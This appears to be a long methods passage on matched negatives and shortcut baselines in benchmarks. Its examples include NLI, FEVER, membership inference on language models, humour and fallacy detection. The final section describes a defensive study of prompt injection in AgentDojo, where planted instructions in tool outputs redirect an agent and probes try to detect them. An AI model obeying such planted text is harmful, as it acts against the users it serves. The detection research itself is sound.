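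When a property depends on several items, or several parts of an input, a per-item baseline gives a simple check on the negatives. This baseline is a classifier that scores one item or part at a time. Suppose the health team wants to detect passages that contradict a claim. If every claim appears once with a passage that contradicts it and once with a passage that supports it, a classifier that reads only the claims can't do better than guessing. If a claim-only classifier does beat guessing on a benchmark, the claims in the positives must differ from those in the negatives, and a detector could score well without comparing claims with passages.

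### Hypotheses without premises

SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs that Gardner and colleagues searched for predictive words, is designed for natural language inference. The first sentence in each pair, the premise, is a photo caption. Crowd workers read each caption and wrote three second sentences, called hypotheses: one that followed from the caption, one that contradicted it and a neutral one that did neither. Each premise therefore appears with all three labels, so the premise alone does not reveal the label. But the workers knew which label they were writing for, and their writing habits could reveal it.

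Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the words and two-word phrases in the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On two test sets from MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, it was right 53.9% and 52.3% of the time, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

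To write a sentence that followed from a caption, workers often used vaguer words, such as "animal" for a dog or "instrument" for a guitar. For a neutral sentence, they added something plausible, such as a purpose or the adjective "tall". For a contradiction, they used words like "nobody", or described people as sleeping when they were active in the caption. The word "cat" also indicated a contradiction, probably because so many captions were about dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example turned two running dogs into "animals outdoors" and had puppies running "to catch a stick". Length was also informative, since half of the sentences with at least 12 tokens were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer followed from the caption.

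Gururangan and colleagues then tested three models that read both sentences. They divided the SNLI test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and examples that it had got wrong. The best model scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on the workers' habits. The gap supports this, but 72.7% is still more than twice the score for guessing, on examples where using the hypothesis alone had produced the wrong label. The models must have used the premises too, though less successfully than their overall scores suggested.

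Deleting the easy examples may not repair the dataset. If a team deletes the contradictions that contain "no", the word will appear mostly in hypotheses with the other two labels, which creates a new shortcut.

A model can also predict a label from the hypothesis alone when nobody wrote the hypothesis to fit that label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. It was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of them. The table shows test accuracy on seven of the ten.

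| Dataset | How its builders made the pairs | Hypothesis only | Commonest label | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 69.0% | 34.3% | 89.3% |
| SPR | Converted from labels for sentence roles | 86.6% | 65.4% | 80.6% |
| FN+ | Converted from judgments of paraphrases | 61.1% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| DPR | Converted from a pronoun task | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |
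| SciTail | Workers labelled existing sentences | 66.6% | 60.0% | 77.3% |
| SICK | Workers labelled rule-made sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| MPE | Workers labelled simplified captions | 42.4% | 42.4% | 56.3% |

On FN+, the classifier seems to have detected bad grammar. The dataset's builders made negatives by replacing a word with one that workers had rejected as a paraphrase, which could produce sentences such as "That is the road the system works". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 by hand. Of the hypotheses the classifier correctly labelled as following from the premise, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not following.

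SPR contains statements such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which a reader can judge without any premise. The hypothesis-only classifier beat the best published result on it. Poliak and colleagues don't treat this as a statistical quirk, because knowing that campaigns aren't sentient is a legitimate part of understanding language. But such examples can't test whether a model draws inferences from the premise.

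In DPR, the pronoun in a sentence is replaced with either the right noun or the wrong one. The hypothesis-only classifier scored no better than guessing, but neither did the best published model, so the classifier's failure alone doesn't prove that the dataset is free of shortcuts.

### Claims without evidence

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which each claim is labelled by whether the evidence supports it, refutes it or is insufficient to decide. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained the language model BERT to predict these labels from the claims alone. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and was only 8 percentage points behind a leading system that used the evidence.

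FEVER's annotators created false claims by altering original ones, often with a negation. In the training data, 83% of the uses of "did not" and 88% of the uses of "failed to" were in refuted claims. In the development data, which researchers use to compare systems, the figures were 90% and 96%, so predicting "refuted" from these phrases worked there too.

BERT had trained on Wikipedia, so it might also have learned which claims were false. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler network whose word representations started as random numbers, so it had no prior knowledge of the world. It still scored 54.1%, compared with 57.3% when it started from pretrained representations. World knowledge therefore doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Relying on it would also be risky, because the right answer can change with the evidence. For example, the claim "Halep failed to ever win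 a Wimbledon title" was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019.

Schuster and colleagues built a test in which the claim alone doesn't help predict the label. They started with a claim and its evidence, such as a claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a passage that agrees. They then wrote a second claim and passage with the same relation but the opposite fact, here that he is American. Combining each claim with each passage gives four pairs. The passage supports the claim in two of them and refutes it in the other two, so every claim and every passage appears once with each label. The full test has 956 pairs, and two people agreed with the labels on 94% of a sample.

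Three systems that scored 80.8% to 86.2% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims scored only 55.9% to 58.7% on the new pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The original pairs can't have been unusually difficult for the leading system, because Schuster and colleagues chose ones it had classified correctly. They also gave more weight to training examples in which a give-away phrase appeared with an unexpected label. This raised BERT's score on the new pairs from 58.3% to only 61.6% and lowered its score on the original data by 1.6 points.

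Comparing results from one part of the input with results from the whole can also show that the other part contributes nothing. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) trained RoBERTa on three-way FEVER and obtained 61.5% from claims alone and 88.9% with the evidence. On a two-label version of Liar-Plus, a dataset for detecting false statements, it obtained 72.6% from the claim alone and 70.5% with the accompanying sentence added. The paper notes that this sentence isn't evidence, so a score on Liar-Plus doesn't measure how well a system checks claims against evidence.

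Dataset builders have since tried to fix such leaks in several ways, including more varied wording, filters that remove easy examples, and several rounds of annotation. *HypoNLI* (2020) warns that changing the annotation process makes it slower and more expensive, and instead tries to correct for the bias during training. Having language models write the examples doesn't remove the leaks either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on three datasets written by language models, and they reached high accuracy, as such classifiers do on SNLI. They transferred much better to other models' writing than to the human writing in SNLI, which suggests that language models share writing habits.

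*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) tests dependence on the claim more directly, by keeping the claim in FEVER examples and swapping the evidence. A classifier on a pretrained model was about 84% accurate with access to the claim, but its predictions tended to stay the same after the swap. A version with access to only the evidence was about 44% accurate. After the swap, its predictions matched the new evidence in about 46% of cases and the original label in about 23%. Access to the claim does not always make a classifier insensitive to the evidence, however. In a model trained from scratch, the predictions of a classifier with access to both matched the new evidence 97.2% of the time.

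### Detecting training data without the model

Researchers use membership inference to decide whether a language model was trained on a particular text, which matters for copyright, privacy and benchmark contamination. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others non-members. The methods are called attacks, and most rely on signs in the model's outputs, such as unusually high probabilities for the words of the text.

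The text alone should not reveal whether a model was trained on it. If a developer shuffles a collection and trains on a random half, both halves contain the same kinds of text. But developers often don't release such a split, so researchers collect members (texts the model was trained on) and non-members afterwards. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that classifiers can then tell the two apart without querying the model. They tested these "blind" classifiers, which see only the texts, on eight published datasets or reconstructions of them.

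| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
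| LAION-MI | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The simplest of their three methods, date detection, uses a short program to extract the dates from a text and predicts "member" if they all fall before a threshold. WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are from 2023 or later. Date detection therefore caught 52.3% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate, more than the best attack did.

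A bag-of-words classifier can use many other signs of period and subject. Das and colleagues trained it on 80% of the texts and tested it on the remaining 20%, so it couldn't just memorise the members. The 94.7% on WikiMIA comes from this test.

Their third method, greedy rare-word selection, looks for features that are rare but nearly always indicate membership. For each phrase of one to five words, the program divides the share of members that contain it by the share of non-members that contain it. It selects the phrase with the highest ratio, then repeats the procedure. A text counts as a member if it contains any of the selected phrases. The method suits tests with a low false-positive rate, where a classifier needs to be very confident about a few texts but can ignore the rest.

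The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the bag-of-words and greedy methods learn from labelled members and non-members, while many attacks only apply a threshold to a model's score. On three datasets, the blind classifiers won by less than one point, so it is safer to say they matched the attacks there. But even a match means the published score is no evidence that the attack extracts anything about the training data from the model.

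Das and colleagues conclude that these evaluations provide no evidence about whether the models reveal their training data. An attack might still work on a fair test.

### Why narrow date ranges and filters still leaked

Several dataset builders knew about the problem with dates. One team compared all the arXiv papers in a training collection with papers from the month after the collection ended. But any paper from long before that month had to be a member of the collection, and the years in its citations gave a good estimate of its age. Das and colleagues guessed "member" if a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later, which identified 10.6% of the members with no false positives.

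The same researchers later narrowed the members to February 2023 and the non-members to March, but March papers were still about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". That month, OpenAI released GPT-4 and a large computer vision conference had its submission deadline. Signs of February were weaker, but words such as "pre-registered" and "MMoE" still helped the greedy method find members. It caught 2.7% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, a much smaller leak than in the other datasets.

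LAION-MI, a dataset of images and captions, had a different source of leakage. Its builders took non-members from a multilingual collection, translated their captions into English and selected texts that were hard to distinguish from members on average. But the translation program couldn't produce some characters, such as the non-breaking space, which appeared in 0.3% of the members and none of the non-members. A measure of average similarity can miss such a rare difference, but a greedy search for short strings of characters finds it.

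For Project Gutenberg, the builders restricted both classes to books published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had added the members to its website before February 2019 and the non-members afterwards, and in between it had changed details of its prefaces, such as ".htm" to ".html" in a link. A blind classifier that used the start of each file, including the preface, caught 55.1% of the members at a 1% false-positive rate. One that used only the books' text caught 16.6%, slightly less than the published attack's 18.8%. Most of the leak therefore came from the added formatting, but without it the blind classifier still caught more than the 1% expected from guessing.

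Another precaution is to train and test the blind classifier on different authors. BookMIA's texts are excerpts, so the same author can otherwise appear in both sets. When Das and colleagues kept authors separate, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.803. That is below the published attack's 0.880, but it still shows a large difference between members and non-members.

### What fair splits show

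Das and colleagues recommended using models whose developers set aside a random sample before training, such as those trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. But processing after the split can introduce a leak. Suppose a rare document has two copies. If both are in the training half and the developers remove duplicates there, one copy remains. If both are in the held-out half and the developers check that half only against the training half, both remain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that Meeus and colleagues found AUROCs of up to 0.86 for bag-of-words classifiers on some splits processed in a similar way.

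*CheckMIABench* avoids this by using the order of training. Developers shuffle their texts beforehand and often save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. At a given checkpoint, texts that the model has already processed are members and texts it has not yet processed are non-members. Shuffling makes both groups random samples from the same collection. For the Pythia models, four kinds of blind classifier had AUROCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks did no better, with AUROCs of 0.487 to 0.513 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but not the large effects reported in earlier papers.

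Stronger attacks do better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on random subsets of a web corpus. For each text, their attack compares the target model's score with the scores of 128 reference models, only some of which were trained on that text. This corrects for texts that any model would predict well. The AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 against target models trained in the usual way, on each text once. For one small model, training twice on half the data raised it from 0.620 to 0.744. The attack therefore detects real traces of training, but it requires training many additional models.

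Researchers can also match members with non-members instead of splitting at random. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used the training data of the open OLMo 2 models and matched the two groups on vocabulary and length and, where possible, on date and quality. A blind bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.52 in each of nine kinds of text. The best attacks averaged 0.68. Among attacks with an overall AUROC of at least 0.60, the mean was 0.86 on specially written mathematics problems but 0.59 on everything else.

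Shi and colleagues then replaced the matched members with random ones from the same kinds of text, leaving the non-members unchanged. This changed AUROCs by up to 0.42, raising some and lowering others. On web pages about mathematics, the AUROC of an attack based on the model's average loss rose by 0.29, while that of an attack that adjusts for how far a text can be compressed fell by 0.31. Poorly matched negatives can therefore make an attack look weaker or stronger than it is, and a ranking of attacks on such data may be meaningless.

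In the most controlled of these studies, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and how well the model could predict them beforehand. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, inserting one randomly chosen document from each pair as the member. The data and their order were otherwise the same as in the original run, so the original model served as a control.

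The main results concern 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and that it saw at most once. Attacks without a reference model had AUROCs of 0.517 to 0.566. Using the original model as a reference raised the AUROC to 0.767, but a real attacker would not have such an exact counterpart. Using a released checkpoint from before the stage, which an attacker could have, gave 0.603.

Even 0.767 was too low for reliable decisions about single documents. At a 1% false-positive rate with one threshold for all sources, the attack caught 3.8% of the members. Non-member arXiv papers had particularly high scores, which raised the threshold for every source. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack caught 16.5% of members on average and 52.0% for posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, though these rates depend on only a few false positives. Repetition also made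 documents easier to detect. The attack caught 79% of the arXiv papers that the model was trained on eight times, again with a threshold that depended on very few non-members.

### Groups of items

Banaei and colleagues also asked whether a model had trained on a whole collection, which is a question about a group of items. Other detectors examine several messages from one user, or posts from several accounts. A per-item baseline scores each item in a group separately and combines the scores with a fixed rule, such as taking the highest or the average. It has no rule for recognising relationships between particular items.

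This baseline isn't always at chance when no single item carries any information. Suppose two witnesses answer the same yes-or-no question, and the target property is that their answers conflict. The baseline scores "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and all four combinations of answers are equally common.

| Answers | Label | Highest score | Lowest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no, no | negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
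| yes, yes | negative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes, no | positive | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| no, yes | positive | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each witness says "yes" half the time in both classes, so one answer alone gives an AUROC of 0.5. The average score also gives 0.5, because a positive scores above half the negatives and below the other half. But the highest score is always 1 for a positive. It beats "no, no" and ties with "yes, yes", so

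$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.75$$

A team that tested only single answers, or only their average, would miss this. The team has to run the per-item baseline with several combination rules instead of assuming the result will be 0.5.

The score also depends on the negatives. If a share $h$ of them are "yes, yes", the highest score gives an AUROC of $1 - h/2$, as in the health example. Raising $h$ above one half doesn't solve the problem, because the lowest score then becomes more informative. Treating a low value as a sign of conflict gives an AUROC of $(1+h)/2$. The better of these two rules therefore scores at least 0.75 for any mix of negatives. On this task, a detector has to beat 0.75 to show that it compares the answers.

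The symmetric fact-checking test has the same structure, since its label depends on whether the claim and the passage agree, and neither is enough on its own to predict it. But when the contradictory facts differ by a negation, a program could score the claim and the passage separately for negation, take the higher score, and perhaps do better than guessing.

A baseline that scores each item separately and adds the scores can do well even when the negatives are well chosen. Suppose a plan requires two ingredients, and the property is that a user asks about both. The label depends on both items, but if all four combinations of asking and not asking are equally common, a detector can separate the classes perfectly by counting the ingredients the user asks about, because only positives reach 2.

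Negatives on a different topic can also help a baseline that sees only one item. Suppose the positives are harmful requests that users have split into several innocent-looking chemistry questions, and the benign groups are conversations about recipes and holidays. A baseline that counts words in single messages would separate the groups by topic. The same would happen if a benchmark compared coordinated accounts that discuss an election with ordinary accounts that discuss gardening. In both cases, the benign groups need items that are on the same subject as the positives but aren't part of a common plan.

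The experiment by Banaei and colleagues provides a measured example of how topic can mislead a test on a group. They defined a document's gain as the change in its average log-probability per token between the original model and the one that trained on the inserted documents:

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{inserted}}(d) - L_{\text{original}}(d)$$

With matched non-members, averaging these per-item scores raises the AUROC from 0.767 for one document to 0.949 for collections of ten and 0.990 for collections of twenty. An estimated 13 matched pairs are enough to give a conventional statistical test an 80% chance of detecting that a model was trained on a collection.

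But most of the inserted text came from arXiv, and the model also became better at predicting arXiv papers it had never seen. Their average gain was 0.0421, compared with 0.0107 for unseen Wikipedia pages. This difference of 0.0314 is larger than the effect of being in the training data, which was only 0.0232 for an arXiv paper measured against its matched partner. An auditor who compared a collection of unseen arXiv papers with unseen Wikipedia pages could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had trained on the papers. Adding more papers makes the error worse, because averaging reduces the random variation between documents but not the difference between topics.

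## Building negatives that share the style but lack the property

The auditor could avoid this error by comparing the arXiv papers with other arXiv papers. Benchmark builders can do the same for other properties by finding or making a matched negative for each positive. They have four main ways to do it.

| Method | In the health example | What stays fixed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting look-alikes | Search existing text for true claims that resemble the false ones | The features used in the search | Close matches can be rare, and someone has to check the labels |
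| Minimal edits | Change "Antibiotics cure influenza" to "Antibiotics cure strep throat" | Nearly all the wording | Each item needs an editor, and many edits fail |
| Fresh writing | Write a new true claim about antibiotics in the same tone and at the same length | The features named in the instructions | Someone has to check that each text follows the instructions |
| Clean twins | Take an article as it was before someone inserted a false claim | Everything except the insertion | The method only works if the property arrives as a separate part |

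### Selecting look-alikes

Humour researchers were early to select negatives that resembled their positives. In *Humor Recognition and Humor Anchor Extraction*, Yang, Lavie and colleagues (2015) took negatives for two collections of jokes from Associated Press news, the New York Times, Yahoo Answers and proverbs. They warned that a bag-of-words model might do well without detecting humour, because the jokes were often about daily life while the news was sometimes about war or politics. So they kept a negative sentence only if every word in it also appeared somewhere in the jokes and it was similar in length to the jokes.

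A program can easily apply this filter, but the vocabulary rule removes only words that are unique to the negatives. "Sanctions" can appear in a news negative only if some joke uses it too. The jokes can still contain words that no negative contains, and a word such as "wife" can be much more common in jokes than in news. A baseline that counts words can use both differences. The rule also becomes weaker as the collection of jokes grows, because a larger collection permits more words. The two collections had 2,423 puns and 16,000 one-liners. Yang and colleagues also assumed that every sentence from their four sources was unfunny, so they didn't have to check the labels.

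Selection can give a closer match when the positives and negatives are answers to the same question. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* uses such answers to train a text encoder, which represents each text as a list of numbers. The encoder should give two answers similar lists only if they state the same fact. Existing encoders do this poorly. When the researchers changed only the key fact in correct answers, one encoder gave the original and changed versions an average similarity of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1.

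To get training examples, they sampled several answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B, and a second language model marked each answer right or wrong. A training example consists of two right answers, which should end up close together, and a negative, which should end up further away. The encoder's training minimises

$$\max(0,\; s^{-} - s^{+} + 0.2)$$

where $s^{+}$ is the similarity of the two right answers and $s^{-}$ is the similarity of a right answer to the negative. Suppose $s^{+}$ is 0.90. If the negative answers an unrelated question, $s^{-}$ might be 0.10. The result is then zero and the encoder learns nothing from the example. If the negative is a wrong answer to the same question and $s^{-}$ is 0.91, the result is 0.21, so the encoder has to change.

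The researchers then used each encoder to estimate how uncertain other language models were about their answers, and measured how well the estimates ranked wrong answers above right ones. The table gives the mean AUROC over 18 combinations of model and dataset.

| Training | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Pairs of right answers only, no negatives | 0.650 |
| None | 0.679 |
| Negatives from other questions | 0.705 |
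| Wrong answers to the same question | 0.759 |

Random negatives gave about a third as much improvement as same-question negatives. The difference was largest on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, where random negatives gave 0.618 and same-question negatives gave 0.741.

However, the negative was always a wrong answer, and no training example paired two wrong answers as similar, so the encoder might have learned to recognise right answers instead of agreement. The paper offers encouraging but weak evidence against this, a single example in which the encoder gave a similarity of 0.980 to two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France.

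### Editing out the property

Selecting negatives works only if suitable texts already exist. In *Reverse-Engineering Satire, or "Paper on Computational Humor Accepted despite Making Serious Advances"*, West and Horvitz (2019) wanted to pair each satirical headline with a serious one. They considered searching the news for the most similar headline from around the same time, but doubted that this would produce many close pairs. Instead, they built an online game in which players edited headlines from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* until they sounded serious. For instance, deleting "Delicious" from "Scientists Discover Delicious New Species" makes it an ordinary science headline.

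The game rewarded players for removing the humour and for changing as little as possible:

$$R = \sqrt{r\left(1 - \frac{d}{m}\right)}$$

Here $r$ is the average probability other players gave to the edited headline being real, $d$ is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, and $m$ is the length of the longer version in words. If a player deletes one word from a five-word headline and $r$ is 0.9, the score is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.8} = 0.85$. The score is zero for an unchanged headline that everyone recognises as satire, and for a serious headline that shares no words with the original.

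Players produced 2,801 edited headlines, of which 1,806 received at least two ratings. A majority of each headline's raters judged 654 of these serious (36%) and 582 satirical, and raters split evenly on the other 570. West and Horvitz used only the 654 judged serious in their later analysis. At that rate, a team would need almost three edits for each usable negative. But only 57% of real headlines from serious news outlets got a majority rating of serious, so the raters probably rejected some good edits too.

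The two aims also conflicted, because a smaller edit keeps the negative closer to the positive but is more likely to retain some of the property. A third of the edits changed only one word, and these were less convincing than edits that changed two.

Editing can also add humour rather than remove it. *Stimulating Creativity with FunLines* (2020) describes a game in which players made a real headline funny by replacing one noun, verb or name with a single word. West and Horvitz chose to remove humour because writing it takes more talent. *The Onion* accepts only 16 of the 600 headlines its writers propose each week.

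Horvitz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting Serious about Humor*, used the edited headlines to measure how much matched negatives improve a humour detector. They trained classifiers on satirical headlines with different kinds of negatives, including headlines edited by language models, and tested every classifier on 750 headlines from highly rated pairs in the original game.

| Negatives used in training | Accuracy, Mistral 7B | Accuracy, RoBERTa |
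|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news headlines | 66.3% | 64.1% |
| Edits by human players | 80.3% | 72.7% |
| Edits by GPT-4 | 76.5% | 69.9% |
| Edits by GPT-3.5 | 72.9% | 65.9% |
| Edits by Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 61.7% |

Human edits raised accuracy by 14 points for one classifier and 9 for the other. Matching the wording alone was not enough, since RoBERTa did worse with Mistral's edits than with unrelated news. The human edits also had an advantage because the test headlines came from the same game. In a separate comparison, annotators took 49% of GPT-4's edits for real headlines, compared with 33% of the players' edits and 81% of actual news, so GPT-4 was probably at least as good as the players at removing the humour.

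Horvitz and colleagues also had GPT-4 remove the humour from tweets that mix English and Hindi. A classifier trained on an existing dataset, whose negatives were ordinary unfunny tweets, wrongly flagged as humorous 77% of the 97 edited tweets that annotators had confirmed as unfunny. When GPT-4's edits made up half of its training negatives, it flagged 42%. But its accuracy on humorous tweets also fell, from 80% to 68%, so the shortcut had accounted for some of its earlier accuracy on them.

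Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) developed minimal editing as a general method in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. Editors change each text just enough to change its label, and the edited copies are added to the training data with the originals. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to testing in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a group of very similar test examples, some with different labels. If each positive has one edited negative, a detector that uses only the wording they share gives both the same label, so it is right about exactly one of them and scores 50%.

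### Writing to a specification: the fallacy study

A negative made by minimally editing a positive keeps most of the positive's wording. If a detector flags it, the cause may be the idea the two texts share or just the leftover words, so the false alarm is hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues therefore had their negatives written from scratch.

To define precisely what a fallacy shares with a sound argument, they used the work of the philosopher Douglas Walton. Walton describes everyday reasoning as a set of reusable patterns, called argumentation schemes, each with critical questions that a sound argument must be able to answer. For an appeal to expert opinion, one question is whether the person cited is a real expert in the relevant field. A climate argument passes if it cites a climatologist, but if it cites a talk-show host, it commits the fallacy known as appeal to authority. A matched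 negative for a fallacy is therefore an argument that uses the same scheme correctly.

Singh and colleagues first looked for such arguments among the negatives of four fallacy benchmarks. Two annotators sorted 183 of these negatives and found only 3. Of the rest, 95 were arguments that used none of the schemes behind the benchmarks' fallacies, and 85 were not arguments, such as fragments and questions. The annotators often disagreed about the rarest category before they discussed their answers, so the count of 3 is approximate, but the true number would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that such arguments are rare among these negatives. Searching for them deliberately was also slow, and the annotators confirmed only 10 of the 25 candidates that the researchers had picked by hand.

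Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, then wrote a matched negative for each fallacy. The instructions were to write a valid argument with the same scheme, topic, conclusion and casual tone, at roughly the same length, but without the original's distinctive phrases. A model from a different developer, DeepSeek, checked the results. For CoCoLoFa, a benchmark of comments on news articles, the checker rejected 128 negatives and kept 655. All but 4 of the rejected arguments used a different scheme from the original. Three people then judged a sample of 72 negatives that had passed, from CoCoLoFa and a collection of Reddit comments, and found 67 valid.

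The matched negatives for CoCoLoFa raised the false-positive rate of a classifier trained on that benchmark from 16.6% to 58.9%. Another classifier, trained and tested on Reddit comments, flagged 5.7% of the ordinary negatives and 62.0% of the matched ones. Undetected fallacies among the matched negatives explain little of this increase, because the CoCoLoFa classifier still flagged 30 of the 53 matched negatives for CoCoLoFa that people had confirmed as valid. It also flagged 7 of the 13 sound arguments with a matching scheme that the annotators had found in existing text, compared with 21 of the 110 other genuine arguments. The sample of 13 is small, but no language model wrote those arguments for the study.

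### The wrong-scheme control

The 58.9% rate still depends on how Gemini writes. The classifier might flag polished arguments more often than hurried comments, whatever their scheme, and a different prompt could change the rate. To separate the effect of the scheme from that of the writing, Singh and colleagues had Gemini write another valid argument for each fallacy, on the same topic and in a similar style but with a different scheme. For the fallacy about the talk-show host, the matched negative might cite a climatologist, while the wrong-scheme negative might generalise from a large set of temperature records.

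They then counted how often the classifier labelled an argument with the original fallacy, here "appeal to authority". If Gemini's style were the problem, it would affect both kinds of negative. But the classifier used that label 40.9 percentage points more often for the matched negatives than for the wrong-scheme ones. It gave the label to only 0.4% of the wrong-scheme negatives, and labelled 85.9% of them with the fallacy that corresponds to the scheme they used.

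The comparison also held up better when Singh and colleagues replaced the classifier with language models that had no special training for the task.

| Detector | Benchmark's own negatives flagged | Matched negatives flagged | Extra use of the original fallacy's name (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 16.6% | 58.9% | 40.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 45.6 |
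| Qwen3.6 27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | 25.5 |

The gap between the two false-positive rates ranges from almost nothing to 42 points, but the difference in the last column is large for every detector. This is because most factors that change a detector's overall rate, such as how readily it flags text or the quality of the generated text, affect both kinds of written negative and largely cancel out in the difference.

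The raw gap also depended on the question. The language models in the table had to choose from a list of fallacies or answer "none". When Singh and colleagues asked only whether the argument contained a fallacy, all three models flagged matched negatives less often than ordinary ones, by 8 to 33 points. They suggest that having to name a type pushes a model towards the scheme it recognises. The name-based comparison can't be made for yes-or-no answers. This evidence gives no reason to expect extra false alarms on correct uses of a scheme when a language model is asked only for a yes-or-no answer.

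Singh and colleagues' classifier may have some ability to tell correct uses of an argument scheme from incorrect ones, although they conclude that it has learned only which scheme an argument uses. Both kinds of negative use a familiar scheme, so a classifier that only recognised schemes should name the scheme equally often in each. Theirs named it in 86% of the wrong-scheme negatives but only about 41% of the matched ones. Its benchmark accuracy of 81.4% also implies that it named roughly four in five real fallacies correctly, about twice its rate on the matched negatives.

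Differences in the writing could also contribute, because the two sets of instructions differed. For the wrong-scheme negatives, Gemini was told to make the new scheme recognisable, to avoid the language of the original fallacy, and not to worry about keeping its conclusion. People judged only 31 of 40 wrong-scheme negatives valid, so some of the classifier's flags on them were correct. The control shows that cues to the scheme strongly affect the verdict, but it can't separate the effect of the reasoning itself from that of the vocabulary that usually goes with it.

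### Selected and written negatives compared

The organisers of Touché 2026, a fallacy detection competition, built their negatives by selecting sound arguments that resembled particular fallacies. To audit these deliberately hard negatives, Singh and colleagues tested all 473 with the classifier trained on CoCoLoFa. Touché's arguments come from Reddit, so the fair comparisons are with other Reddit material.

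| Negatives | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Reddit negatives | 16.3% |
| Touché's selected look-alikes | 26.2% |
| Matched negatives written by Gemini | 42.9% |

By this measure, selecting negatives made them harder, but only by about a third as much as writing them did. When the classifier flagged a Touché argument, it predicted the fallacy the argument was meant to resemble only 15% of the time. Singh and colleagues infer that resembling a fallacy is a looser requirement than answering its critical question.

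They also considered whether the written negatives were more polished. Touché provides its arguments in raw form and in a tidier version with the necessary context. The classifier flagged 24.6% of the raw versions and 26.2% of the tidier ones, so that amount of polishing makes little difference.

A third version was rewritten using the fallacy and scheme labels, and the classifier flagged 36.6% of it, even though the arguments were the same. Singh and colleagues exclude this version as an artifact of construction, but the same problem may affect their matched negatives, because Gemini also had the scheme label when it wrote them. Knowing the label may lead a writer to make the scheme more obvious, which could account for much of the gap between selected and written negatives.

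### Clean twins and the prompt-injection study

The text an attacker plants in a prompt injection is separate from the material around it, so removing it leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged. Kale and Vishwanath used this to build negatives that match the positives more closely than selection or rewriting usually allows.

Kale and Vishwanath used AgentDojo, which simulates an AI agent's work in banking, an office workspace, the messaging service Slack and travel booking. The agent reads material through software tools and then acts. They recorded about 23,000 runs for each of six open models, some with planted instructions and some without, and trained probes on the model's activations just before each action. They labeled an example positive if the agent had just read planted text.

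Researchers usually take the negatives from other moments in the same attacked runs. These come from the same tasks and the same model, so they look well matched. But attacks in AgentDojo arrive at predictable points in a run, and they usually add text. To see how much this gives away, Kale and Vishwanath trained a logistic regression on seven numbers:

- the step number
- the number of messages so far
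- the number of tool outputs so far
- whether the latest message is a tool output
- the length of the whole prompt
- the length of the latest tool output
- the total length of all tool outputs

This baseline uses four numbers describing the position in the conversation, along with lengths, but not the conversation's words or the model's activations. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 on new tasks in the applications it was trained on, and 0.91 to 0.96 in new applications. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00, so little of their performance requires detecting the injection. Without the lengths, the four position numbers scored 0.80 to 0.86.

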